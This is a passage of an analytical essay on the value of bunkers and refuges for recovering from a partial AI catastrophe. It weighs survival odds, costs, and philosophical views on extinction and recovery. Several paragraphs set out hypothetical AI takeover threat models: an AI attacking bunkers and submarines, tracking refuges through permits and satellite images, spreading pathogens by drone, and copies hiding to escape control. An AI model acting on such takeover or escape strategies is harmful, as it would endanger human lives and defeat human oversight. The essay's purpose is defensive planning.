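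Beckstead says no more about AI than that, but it is enough to cover a total loss of control. Even if the AI left the refuge alone, the conclusion would hold, because the residents would still have no way to regain control. In a partial loss of control, however, the hostile force fails to keep its hold. By treating every AI catastrophe as overkill, Beckstead in effect assumes that q is zero. He doesn't consider how a refuge would fare after people had defeated a takeover attempt.

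Underkill scenarios leave enough people, resources, skills and coordination for recovery without a refuge. Hanson included earthquakes among the disasters in which refuges might help, assuming that ever larger ones are possible but increasingly rare. Beckstead replies that rock breaks before it can store enough energy for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and was nowhere near a global catastrophe. A loss of control over AI that wrecked one country's power grid would also be underkill.

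He adds a category for environmental damage that outlasts any refuge, such as the effects of a nearby supernova. He excludes gradual changes such as the rise of a totalitarian regime, for which he thinks refuges would be of limited use. Refuges would also be of limited use against a slow loss of human influence to AI.

The remaining cases are global food crises, social collapse and the rare disasters that only people in a refuge could survive. He finds just two candidates for the last group, a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and a cobalt bomb, which is a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radiation. He thinks the bomb is very unlikely and probably could not spread its radiation evenly enough to kill everyone outside a refuge.

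### The refuges that already exist

Beckstead shows that many existing places would partly serve as refuges, so a new refuge adds only what those places lack.

Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for its whole population and a million more people, and food for four and a half months. The United States spent billions of dollars during the Cold War on bunkers for its leaders. One private company estimates that 10,000 people on three continents have access to its shelters, which can support occupants for six months to five years. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples know how to live without modern technology and rarely meet anyone who could infect them.

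The existing refuges all have weaknesses. Leaders might not reach their bunkers in time, and submarine crews were still almost entirely male when Beckstead wrote, which would make it hard to repopulate the Earth. Uncontacted peoples might survive nearly anything but never rebuild an industrial society. A purpose-built refuge could fix these problems by keeping a group of trained men and women inside at all times.

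Existing refuges would probably do worse against AI than against a volcano. An AI trying to win a conflict would have strong reasons to attack leaders' bunkers and armed submarines first, and little reason to attack an uncontacted people in the Amazon. This makes a civilian refuge somewhat more valuable than Beckstead's survey suggests, because the military ones might already be destroyed. But an AI trying to prevent human recovery would have more reason to destroy a refuge built to help humanity recover than a nearby fishing village.

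### Hazards that pass and adversaries that search

An AI catastrophe could involve a released pathogen, a collapsed power grid or a violent takeover attempt, and each would pose a very different danger to a refuge.

Most residents should survive a pandemic if they are already isolated when the pathogen appears and stay inside until it dies out, because a pathogen can't deliberately seek out people who avoid it. Snyder-Beattie and Alley suggest rotating teams in and out, and testing them extensively for any kind of germ, so that some people are in quarantine before anyone notices an outbreak. In a well-run refuge like this, s could be above 90 percent.

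Beckstead thinks a pandemic would be extremely unlikely to reach every isolated group unless someone made a special effort, such as spraying the pathogen from aircraft over uncontacted peoples. Few terrorists would be able or willing to do this, but if an AI released the pathogen and was still active, it might be able to do it easily with a large fleet of drones.

A grid collapse poses little threat to a refuge with its own power and food, so s would be close to 100 percent. Hungry people from nearby towns might be the main danger.

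A takeover attempt would be much worse for a refuge. During the fighting, an AI would have reason to strike any place from which people could organise resistance. After its defeat, surviving copies might still control weapons for months. They might also have located the refuge from permits, purchase orders, contractors' emails or satellite images of the excavation.

A commenter on the post by Linch Zhang's group asked how often a bunker would have to be well hidden to be useful, and gave the example of a world war in which automated weapons seek out bunkers. The commenter wanted several bunkers in different regions, some of them very secret, but advised against keeping the first one secret. Secrecy would conflict with much of what makes a refuge work, because staff rotations and deliveries create traffic, outside inspectors have to know the location, and broadcasting advice to survivors reveals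 it.

How long the danger lasts matters most when something is searching for the refuge. If the remains of an AI have a 10 percent chance each year of finding and destroying a refuge, the refuge has a 90 percent chance of surviving one year but only a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten. If the yearly risk is 30 percent, those chances fall to 70 percent and 3 percent.

A long stay is difficult even without an adversary. Salotti (2023), in *LONG TERM SHELTERS TO AVOID HUMANITY EXTINCTION*, considers how people might survive underground for decades after a giant comet made the surface unlivable. He describes three categories of shelter. Category A shelters rely on stored supplies and suit stays of two or three years. Category B shelters produce everything they need but have little margin for failure. Category C shelters have three times the capacity they need in every system, which gives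 each system two backups.

Salotti adds up the hours of work that survival requires to test whether a group can support itself. Each person has about 2,740 working hours a year, after allowing for sleep and for those who can't work. Larger groups need less work per person because they share things such as tools. If ten people can manage with two hammers, each spends a fifth as much time making and repairing hammers as someone living alone. In a category C shelter, survival should take only a third of the available hours, or about 910 per person per year.

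Even then, he warns, living conditions might slowly get worse until everyone died, and calculations might show that the refuge would have to be an underground city of a million people. A long-lasting shelter is also easier for an AI to find, because a settlement with its own power station and metalworks gives off heat, while a small store of dried food does not.

### Why s and d pull against each other

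If a refuge survives a disaster, many other people often do too, and they may rebuild without the refuge's help. A disaster that leaves nobody else able to rebuild is often severe enough to destroy the refuge. High values of s therefore tend to come with low values of d.

d combines the chance that recovery would fail without the refuge and the chance that, in that case, the refuge would make it succeed. The table shows an invented example with three levels of severity.

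| Partial catastrophe | Share of cases | s | Recovery fails without refuge | Refuge then changes the outcome | s × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60% | 95% | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Intermediate | 30% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| Severe | 10% | 5% | 90% | 50% | 2.3% |

The average of s × d, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 1.2 percent. Intermediate catastrophes account for nearly three-quarters of it, although they make up less than a third of the cases.

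Estimating s and d separately would give an answer almost four times too high. The average of s across the three rows is about 73 percent and the average of d is 6.4 percent, which multiply to 4.7 percent. This combines a refuge's good odds of surviving mild catastrophes with its great usefulness in severe ones. Defining d only over the catastrophes that the refuge survives avoids the error, and in this example lowers d from 6.4 percent to 1.7 percent.

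The conflict is weaker when the refuge offers protection that people outside lack, and quarantine is the best example. A pathogen could kill nearly everyone exposed to it and leave isolated residents unharmed, so both s and d could be high. Thick walls help less against a nuclear war, because most of the world's people live far from any target. Beckstead cites a 1979 US Office of Technology Assessment study that estimated an all-out war would kill 35 to 77 percent of Americans and 20 to 40 percent of Russians within 30 days. Billions of people elsewhere would still be alive at that point, and hunger would be the main threat to them.

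Building several refuges raises s more than it raises d. If each of three refuges has an independent 50 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 87.5 percent. But if the same contractor's files list all three, an AI can find them as easily as it could find one. Once one refuge has survived, a second adds much less to the chance of recovery.

### When a refuge would be decisive

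A refuge would most clearly be decisive if an AI released a devastating pathogen while it still needed people to run power stations and make computer parts, because killing them would also stop the machines it ran on. Residents of a quarantined refuge could then come out to face no adversary and very few competitors for resources. Among disasters that would otherwise quickly lead to extinction, Beckstead considers an engineered pandemic the most plausible case for refuges, since their residents might be the only survivors who could rebuild an advanced society. He cites the historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that modern technology depended on particular cultural practices around science and industry and might never have developed without them. On that view, uncontacted peoples might not repeat the process, though there is no guarantee that a refuge would either.

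This scenario needs an AI that can design such a weapon but badly misjudges how much it depends on people, or doesn't care. It could happen only while AI systems are very good at biology and robots can't yet run an industrial economy.

A refuge might also matter in a famine after a nuclear war, which an AI could start while trying to take over. There might be enough food for some people to live until harvests returned, but not for everyone. Fighting could destroy the food, or equal sharing could spread it so thinly that everyone starved. A secret refuge with its own supplies would avoid both dangers, but Beckstead points out that an armed group could do the same by seizing a few grain elevators. Humanity's ancestors also survived huge volcanic eruptions that would have darkened the sky, including one about 74,000 years ago.

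If society collapses but many people live, the refuge's small size becomes the main problem. Beckstead expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive such a collapse, or more than 800,000 of 8 billion. A refuge with 1,000 residents would hold at most about one in 800 survivors and add almost nothing to the world's supply of food, tools or skills.

Hanson suggested filling refuges with subsistence farmers and hunter-gatherers, because 100 people could not run an industrial economy and might not even manage to farm at first. Beckstead replies that plenty of farmers, hunters and survivalists would be alive outside. He thinks a refuge might still matter because it would have food, tools, skills and organisation in one place, while other survivors were scattered and struggling to work together. He considers this coordination and a refuge's isolation during a food crisis the most promising benefits.

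Survivors of an AI catastrophe, unlike survivors of a famine, would also have to keep the AI from coming back. A refuge could store computers that had never been connected to a network and house engineers who knew how to check other machines for hidden copies. Survivors might then be able to safely restore electricity and communications that they would otherwise have to leave off. The refuge proposals of Hanson, Matheny, Jebari and Zhang's group don't include these provisions. Armies and laboratories might have similar equipment, but they would be likely targets.

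Beckstead concludes that refuges are very unlikely to hold the only survivors of a period of intense destruction, and he somewhat doubts that they would be crucial in a food crisis or a collapse. He guesses that other measures would help more, such as ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security, strategic additions to the skills and food needed for rebuilding, and tests of ways to expand food production quickly. Several of these are recovery preparedness or closely related to it, so his scepticism applies to refuges in particular and gives a funder some reason to prefer food plans and radio networks to bunkers.

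### Ranges for s and d

Nobody has measured s or d for a partial AI catastrophe, but the arguments suggest rough limits for a well-run refuge.

A reasonable range for s is 30 to 90 percent. The upper figure applies if most partial catastrophes are pandemics, blackouts or short conflicts that never reach a remote site. The lower figure applies if parts of the AI often stay active for a year or more and have a good idea where the refuges are.

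The chance that recovery would otherwise fail might be 10 to 40 percent. The chance that a refuge would then reverse the failure might be 1 to 20 percent, since the refuge would usually be a very small part of what survived. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 to 8 percent for d.

The values of s and d tend to move in opposite directions. If 90 percent of refuges survive because most partial catastrophes are mild, d is likely to be near the bottom of its range, and s × d is about 0.1 percent. If d is as high as 8 percent, the catastrophes are severe and s is unlikely to exceed 50 percent, so s × d is unlikely to exceed 4 percent. A range of 0.1 to 4 percent is therefore more sensible than the 0.03 to 7 percent that comes from multiplying the two lowest values and the two highest.

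A refuge designed only for pandemics would be near the bottom of this range unless AI catastrophes usually began with a pathogen.

### What a refuge would cost

The two most common cost estimates differ by up to a factor of 200, and both come from people interested in building refuges.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who later ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, estimated that a bunker would cost $100 million to $300 million if outside contractors did the work. Snyder-Beattie and Alley describe this as a ballpark figure from a shallow investigation by someone without expertise in logistics. They don't say how many people the bunker would hold, how long it would last or whether the estimate includes running costs.

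Ulrik Horn, who has worked on refuge projects since 2022, estimates that a refuge would cost $200 million to $20 billion, including about 20 years of operation. A team from different backgrounds first specified what he calls an "ultimate bunker". Horn then used reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's cost from what similar projects actually cost. This guards against planners' usual optimism, but the answer depends on which projects count as similar, and nobody has built a refuge like this one. *Fønix*, the announcement of his own refuge project, used building a wind farm as the comparison.

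Horn says much of the uncertainty about cost comes from a few design choices. A bunker near a reliable source of hydroelectric power would be far cheaper than one with its own small nuclear reactor. Strong filtering uses a lot of electricity, and workers would have to replace the filters from inside without letting anything in. Protecting the air intakes from attackers could be extremely expensive. A refuge meant to survive an AI adversary would need both protected intakes and independent power, so its cost would probably fall in the upper part of the range.

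The lowest figures look too low for a permanently occupied refuge. If 100 residents each cost $100,000 a year, they would cost $200 million over 20 years, which would use up all of Horn's lower estimate and leave nothing to build the refuge. Another informal estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum put even a basic but adequate version at more than $1 billion, mostly for excavation, construction and a nuclear power plant for each bunker.

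Much cheaper shelters exist, but they offer less protection. The American company Vivos offered 1,000-person shelters for $6 million to $20 million each, with food for one year. They stand mostly empty until their owners arrive, so they would fail if the owners were already infected.

Horn, in *Last Line of Defense*, proposes something cheaper still, an inflatable plastic room with filtered air kept at slightly higher pressure than outside to keep germs out. He designed it for mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. At scale, he expects the materials to cost less than $10,000 per person for each year of protection. The first commercial unit would sell for $39,000 and hold up to four people, but that price covers only the protective shell. Horn had a financial interest in the idea, since he had recently started a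 company and was considering making the shelters commercially. A plastic room would not protect people from a drone, but it might save them from a pathogen that an AI released, as long as they had power for the fans.

A funder with a billion dollars could buy between three and ten bunkers by Snyder-Beattie's estimate, but only a twentieth of the most expensive one in Horn's range.

### Grilo's estimate for biological risk

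Vasco Grilo, who writes about cost-effectiveness on the Effective Altruism Forum, used Horn's range to estimate what a bunker would achieve. He assumes it would open at the end of 2030, operate for 20 years and halve the risk of human extinction from biological causes.

Grilo bases his estimate of the risk on the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave a 0.01 percent chance of biological extinction by 2100. Spreading that risk evenly over the period gives 0.00269 percent for 2031 to 2050, or about 0.27 basis points. Halving it would reduce the risk by 0.13 basis points. Grilo divides this reduction by a cost of $398 million and gets 0.34 basis points per billion dollars.

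This rate is about seven times Open Philanthropy's conservative figure of 0.05, as Grilo notes, but only about a twenty-fourth of Impact List's figure of 8 for AI safety. It can't hold for a full billion dollars, because a gain of 0.34 basis points would exceed the entire 0.27 basis points of risk that the bunker is supposed to reduce. The rate applies to the first bunker, and a second could remove only part of the remaining risk.

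The $398 million figure is near the bottom of a range that reaches $20 billion because Grilo averages the number of bunkers a billion dollars would buy, instead of the cost of a bunker. He treats Horn's two figures as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which has a median of $2 billion and a mean of about $10 billion. A billion dollars would buy an average of 2.5 bunkers, since low costs raise this average the most, and a billion divided by 2.5 is about $400 million.

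That method is correct for something a funder can buy in any quantity, such as grain. For a single bunker that the funder will finish whatever it costs, the right figure is the expected gain divided by the expected cost, which is only about 0.01 basis points per billion. A funder who could learn the true cost early and stop if it was too high would do better.

The other inputs matter just as much. The table changes one at a time and leaves the rest of Grilo's calculation as it is.

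| Change | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| The bunker costs $2 billion, the median | 0.07 |
| The bunker costs $10 billion, the mean | 0.01 |
| The bunker removes 1 percent of the risk instead of 50 percent | 0.007 |
| The risk is 100 to 300 times higher | 34 to 100 |

Grilo's assumption that a bunker halves the risk has little support. Snyder-Beattie and Alley say that most of the projects on their list, which includes refuges, could each reduce catastrophic biological risk by more than about 1 percent. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie said his team expects its four-part plan to reduce the risk by at least half. Grilo assumes that a bunker alone would achieve the minimum reduction that the team expects from the whole plan.

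The last row reflects a disagreement about the size of the danger. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1 to 3 percent within our lifetimes, while the superforecasters put it at 0.01 percent by 2100. If he is right and the first bunker could halve the risk, building it would be more cost-effective than AI safety, going by Impact List's figure.

Grilo himself expects the true value to be far below 0.34. He thinks the superforecasters overestimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war by a factor of a million, and suspects they also overestimated biological risk.

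He also doubts that extinction by disease would permanently end intelligent life on Earth, because another intelligent species might evolve. He estimates only a 0.05 percent chance that none would after an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, assuming that full recovery would take 132 million years on average and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion. If the same figure applied to disease, it would reduce the bunker's long-term value by a factor of about 2,000. But the 132 million years is a guess based mainly on how long ago the dinosaurs died out, and we know of only one species that has evolved the ability to build a technological civilisation.

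Grilo does not apply the same discount to AI, because he thinks an AI that caused human extinction would probably also stop any later species from taking charge of the future.

Horn responds to such comparisons by arguing that refuges are more certain to work. A shelter will protect people from at least some biological catastrophes, whereas a given approach to AI safety may achieve nothing. A well-funded building project also depends less on other people's decisions than a campaign for a new law does. This is a good argument about s for a pathogen, but it doesn't address whether the people inside would be needed afterwards.

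### Grilo's estimate for asteroids

In an earlier calculation, Grilo estimated that spending a trillion dollars on refuges against asteroids and comets would reduce the yearly risk of extinction by 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ basis points. If the refuges worked for ten years and the world had 8 billion people, each life saved would cost $207 trillion, about twice the yearly output of the world economy.

The main reason is that the risk is so small. Salotti cites an estimate of about 2 in a trillion for the chance that a giant comet causes human extinction in the next hundred years. By the same method, even a $2 billion bunker that halved this risk for a decade would cost more than $2 trillion per life saved.

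Grilo accepts that refuges would be much more cost-effective than this in practice, because they would also help in disasters that do not cause extinction. He still expects them to fail an ordinary government cost-benefit test by a wide margin.

Lives saved is an odd measure for a refuge, however, because the calculation counts all 8 billion people as saved whenever extinction is avoided, while a refuge would save only those inside it, perhaps a thousand. If only those people were counted, the cost per life saved would be millions of times higher still. Beckstead grants that refuges save few lives for their cost and that any strong case for them must rest on the future generations they might make possible. Grilo's figure is about 6 × 10⁻¹² basis points per billion dollars over the ten years, which is negligible whether one counts present lives or future generations.

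### Estimates for AI

Neither calculation concerns AI, and nobody appears to have published one that does. AI Impacts, a research group, has estimated the cost of reducing extinction risk by 0.01 percent, but it used asteroid defence and climate change as examples and did not consider refuges.

Grilo's method could be adapted to AI. The chance of a partial AI catastrophe, p × q, would replace the biological risk, and s × d would replace the 50 percent of that risk that he assumes a bunker removes. On almost any estimate of p and q above zero, the risk would be far larger than the superforecasters' 0.27 basis points. But the bunker would remove only 0.1 to 4 percent of that risk, and its price would have to include protection against an adversary that might search for it.

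## What recovery is worth compared with extinction

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the war that kills everyone prevents all later generations from existing.

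With today's population, the 99 percent war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the war that kills everyone would kill 80 million more. A refuge for 1,000 people would prevent almost none of these deaths. Its value lies in the later generations its residents might make possible if nobody else could rebuild. If Parfit is right, turning extinction into recovery saves nearly all the value of the future, so v is close to 1. If only the people alive at the time count, v is about 0.01 for a recovery after 99 percent of them have died.

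### The lost future

Parfit's comparison influenced the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who both judge a catastrophe mainly by the potential humanity loses. According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximise total well-being should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. That estimate includes the chance of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

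*A simple argument for the badness of human extinction* quotes an early calculation of the stakes by Carl Sagan and Richard Turco. If humans last another 10 million years, as a successful species typically does, and their numbers and lifespans don't grow much, about a quadrillion people will have lived. Sagan and Turco therefore considered extinction roughly a million times worse than the direct effects of a nuclear war, which they put at about a billion deaths. On this scale, a thousand years of rebuilding would take up only a ten-thousandth of the future, so only permanent damage could bring v far below 1.

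All of this assumes that the survivors recover. Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, a guest post on a University of Oxford ethics blog, writes that people could rebuild civilisation after a war that killed 99 percent of people, and probably would. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective*, accept Parfit's ethics but question whether the population would recover. If it never did, such a war would also prevent about 99 percent of later lives, and extinction would be only slightly worse.

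This is the strongest objection to Parfit's comparison from someone who shares his values. Europe's population recovered within a few centuries of the Black Death, which is some reassurance. But medieval survivors had large families, while women in most countries today have too few children to keep the population steady. A funder who relies on Parfit's argument is therefore also assuming that birth rates after a collapse would be high enough for the population to recover.

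### Counting only the people who exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who never come to exist lose nothing on this view, so extinction is bad mainly because it kills those alive at the time. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, considers a third child she could have had but didn't. The child might have been happy, but it is hard to name anyone who is worse off because the child was never born.

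Refuges do very badly on this view. Suppose a bunker for 1,000 people costs $200 million, the bottom of Horn's range, and there is a 2 percent chance of a partial AI catastrophe that would kill its residents if they were outside. If the bunker survives 60 percent of the time, it saves 12 lives on average, at nearly $17 million each. Prevention costs about $300 per life saved if each billion dollars reduces takeover risk by 0.08 percentage points, in line with Impact List's figure for AI safety, and a takeover kills half of humanity, as Greenblatt estimates.

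Food plans could be even more cost-effective. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an AI catastrophe threatens 4 billion people with famine, and a $100 million plan would save 5 percent of them. The plan saves 2 million lives on average, at $50 each. These inputs are invented, but even if they overstate the plan's cost-effectiveness by a factor of 100,000, it would still save lives more cheaply than the bunker. So a person-affecting view counts against refuges but not against recovery preparedness in general.

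Parfit replied to such views with the non-identity problem. Suppose a government adopts an energy policy that will poison people in 300 years. The policy changes who meets whom, and so within a few generations it changes who is born. None of its victims would have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy is worse for none of them, yet most people think it wrong. To explain why, one has to give some weight to how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. This makes future people harder to ignore, though it doesn't quite establish that creating more of them is good.

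One can also value humanity's survival without thinking that additional happy people make the world better. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen describes a view, which he attributes to G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, that humanity is itself valuable and worth conserving. On this view, a refuge could save something of great value even if its thousand residents never had many descendants. It is hard to say how much that is worth compared with preventing billions of deaths.

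### Discounting

Future people may also count for less because they live later. The *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, discounted the future by 0.1 percent a year to allow for the chance of human extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that this rate implies about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. Other economists add pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight simply because it comes later.

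Discounting reduces v because survivors need time to rebuild. Suppose rebuilding takes 300 years, and those years are worth nothing. At 0.1 percent a year, v is then at most 0.74, and at 1 percent it is at most 0.05. Prevention avoids the delay, so a high discount rate favours it over preparations whose main benefit is a distant recovery. (The criticism that the resilience papers discounted too little pointed the other way, because their food plans would save many people soon.)

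The best argument against pure time preference is that a person's suffering is no less bad for happening later. At a rate of 1 percent a year, one death today would be as bad as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which is hard to defend. Economists also discount because they expect later generations to be richer, so that an extra dollar will help them less. But people rebuilding after a collapse would probably be poorer than we are, in which case an extra dollar would help them more.

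### If the danger never passes

*High risk, low reward* (2023), the paper behind Thorstad's post, gives future people full weight and argues that surviving one catastrophe may still be worth little. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and that every century it survives has the same value. The expected value of the future, measured in centuries, is

(1 − r) / r.

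At a risk of 20 percent, this is only four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is nearly a thousand.

Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth f centuries, whatever the risk is. Halving a risk of 20 percent lowers the chance of extinction by ten times as much as halving a risk of 2 percent, but the future it protects is a tenth as long. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century. In this model, the same proportional reduction is no more important when existential risk is very high, though people who consider the risk very high often think it is. If value grows from century to century, a high risk makes the same proportional reduction worth less.

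Later dangers shorten the future after a recovery about as much as they shorten the future without a catastrophe, so most of their effect cancels when a funder compares prevention with preparedness, but the years lost to the catastrophe do not. At a risk of 20 percent per century, people who get through this century can expect five centuries including this one. A catastrophe that ruins the present century leaves at most four of them, so v is at most 0.8. At a risk of 0.1 percent, v could be as high as 0.999.

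Thorstad thinks the best way to avoid his conclusion is to suppose that humanity is in a "time of perils", with a high risk now and a very low one later. If a risk of 20 percent per century lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1 percent per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. (The paper's text gives 160, but its formula and table give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth 0.4 centuries. He compares this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on staying alive makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

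Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for instance more united and more patient. Thorstad replies that uniting the largest nations would multiply the number of people each government cares about by 20 at most, which is far too little. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. But in his model the risk comes from consumption, while the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. Technology meant to make people safer can also add to the danger. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it.

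Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils, which is central here. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that AI poses a transition risk rather than a standing one. Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist, but the danger from AI may be over once people get through the arrival of superintelligence, and a benevolent AI might control other dangers. The post puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent.

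Even a chance that small would change Thorstad's result. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that humanity can expect 5 centuries and a 5 percent chance that it can expect 10,000 centuries. The average is about 505 centuries, and nearly all of that comes from the 5 percent case. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* adds that a civilisation with very advanced technology might create enormous value in a short time, even if it eventually destroyed itself.

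### Facing AI a second time

If AI is a transition risk, the danger passes once a world has developed AI safely. Survivors of a partial loss of control who destroyed the rogue AI and rebuilt would have to go through the transition again, so they would be in a worse position than people who avoided the loss of control.

Suppose a rebuilt world would be as good as the one before the catastrophe, except that it faces another 10 percent risk of an AI catastrophe. If that catastrophe would be final, v is 0.9. If a fifth of such catastrophes were partial, and survivors recovered from half of those and then faced the same odds, v would satisfy

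v = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × v,

which gives about 0.91. (This counts failed recoveries as 0.) The possibility of recovering a second time therefore adds only one percentage point.

A 10 percent risk that returned every century would be much worse, since the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. But a world that had avoided the first catastrophe would face the same recurring risk, so most of the effect on v would cancel out. Repeated risk lowers v most when developing AI safely once ends the danger.

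The catastrophe would also be evidence about how large the risk is. Suppose people thought beforehand that alignment was equally likely to be hard, with a 19 percent chance of catastrophe, or easy, with a 1 percent chance. Their overall estimate of the risk would be 10 percent. After a catastrophe, they should be 95 percent sure that alignment is hard, and their estimate for a second attempt should rise to 18 percent. They would have to reduce the risk by almost half to get back to 10 percent.

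Survivors might well manage that, because they would be more careful. They would already know that AI can escape control, and they might have records of what went wrong. Companies would find it hard to argue against strict rules. The survivors' fear might also last long enough for alignment research to get far ahead of AI development.

But caution fades, and competition between states can weaken it. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War to prevent another, but it failed to stop the Second 20 years later. If rebuilding took 300 years, no one alive would remember the AI catastrophe, and a country that doubted the old stories could gain an advantage by building AI first. Survivors would also know that such systems are possible, and might have old textbooks and computers to copy. A fair guess is that caution would roughly cancel out the bad news about alignment if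 people rebuilt within a generation or two, but would offset much less of it after several centuries.

Survivors could instead ban advanced AI for good, but they would then lose its benefits. In the terms of Growiec and Prettner's model, if AI that serves people would make the future 25 percent better, a world that gave it up would be worth 0.8 of one that used it safely. If AI would make the future a thousand times better, v would fall to 0.001.

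Enforcing a ban could also make the future worse. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that lowers the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero but makes the future 5 percent worse through permanent authoritarian control. If a future with neither extinction nor authoritarian control is worth 1, the expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. Similarly, survivors who could remove a 10 percent AI risk only by setting up a police state that made the future 15 percent worse would do better to take the risk.

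### How good a rebuilt world would be

Even without another AI catastrophe, the survivors might farm and govern themselves well but never rebuild heavy industry. Ruined cities would supply plenty of steel and copper, but people have already burned much of the coal and oil that is easiest to reach. Such a society could last a very long time before an asteroid or a giant volcanic eruption ended it.

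In 1800, when most of the world had not industrialised, about a billion people were alive, an eighth of today's number. If value depends on the number of lives on Earth, a permanently pre-industrial world might be worth about 0.1. If most of the future's value would come from settling space, such a world would be worth almost nothing, and a recovery that stopped there should count as a failure.

Bad institutions could do lasting damage even in a rich world. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would improve over time until they were close to the best possible. If so, v would be near 1 even if recovery began badly. MacAskill and Assadi disagree. They argue that an immortal dictator who controlled everything might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it in case it changed his mind. Different groups might also divide up the world's resources, and only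 some might use their share well. A recovered future could then be worth almost any fraction of the best one.

This is especially concerning after a collapse, when whoever has food and weapons may be able to set the rules. But survivors might also choose better rules than ours. Preserving valuable moral outlooks, which Zhang's working group gave as one purpose of refuges, could help.

MacAskill has argued that the quality of the future deserves about as much attention as survival. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he gives an example in which humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century but, if it survives, its expected future is only 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would gain 2 percent of the best future's value (20 percentage points times 10 percent). Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would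 gain 72 percent (0.8 times the missing 90 percent), or 36 times as much. Raising the future's quality from 10 to 12.5 percent would gain as much as guaranteeing survival.

These figures measure how much there is to gain, but not how much a dollar would achieve. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his approach, because nobody knows how easily people can improve the far future. MacAskill's full series, *Better Futures*, also covers preventing catastrophes short of extinction, which would be a good way to improve the future if worlds that recover tend to stay worse than they would have been without the catastrophe.

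His example also shows that v can exceed 1, because v is measured against the future without a catastrophe, which on his figures is only 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. If survivors built a world 12 percent as good as the best feasible one, v would be 1.2, and if they managed only 5 percent, it would be 0.5.

He expects the worlds that need saving to turn out worse than average, because they are more likely to be badly coordinated or badly led. This applies to worlds where people have already lost control of AI, but also to the worlds that an extra billion dollars spent on prevention would save, since those would otherwise have failed. Much of the effect on v therefore cancels, and only the additional harm that the catastrophe does to institutions lowers it.

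Preparations that improve the recovered world have an advantage over refuges because they help whenever recovery succeeds, while a refuge helps only when it is decisive. Suppose recovery succeeds 70 percent of the time without a refuge. A project that raised v by 0.02, perhaps by preserving a workable constitution and the technical record of the AI's failure, would add 0.014 to R. A refuge with s × d of 2 percent would add the same amount if v − u were 0.7. No one has shown that such a project could raise v by even 0.02, but it would cost far less than a bunker.

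For a recovery that restores both industry and self-government, a reasonable range for v is 0.3 to 0.95. The high end assumes good institutions and a 5 percent risk of a second AI catastrophe. The low end is roughly the product of 0.8 for lasting material losses, 0.6 for worse institutions and 0.7 for a 30 percent risk of a second catastrophe. Lower figures are appropriate for readers who discount heavily or count only existing people.

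### Life under AI rule

If recovery fails, survivors might die out, live on without industry, or lose control again to what remains of the AI. The value of u is an average over these outcomes, and people disagree most about the last.

*Beyond Existential Risk* counts an AI takeover that leads to a future of almost no value as an existential catastrophe, even if the AI conserves people "as we have done with giant pandas". If the value at stake lies in the roughly 10²² star systems that MacAskill and Assadi consider accessible, a comfortable population on one planet accounts for a negligible part of it, and u is close to zero.

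Someone who cares mainly about how people live would set u higher. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and very happy people, and accept that, on a common-sense view, it has a good part of the value of the best possible future. People under a generous AI might be as happy but not free. If freedom accounts for half of the utopia's value and the AI provides the rest, the outcome is worth half as much as the utopia.

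Lasting AI rule could also be worse than extinction. An AI might hold people hostage in a conflict with a rival, or run experiments on digital minds that can suffer. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* says it is a major mistake for MacAskill to exclude negative values from his model of the far future, since people could easily produce a future worse than nothing. MacAskill says such risks deserve serious attention and might be the top priority under some moral views, but his series focuses on making good futures better.

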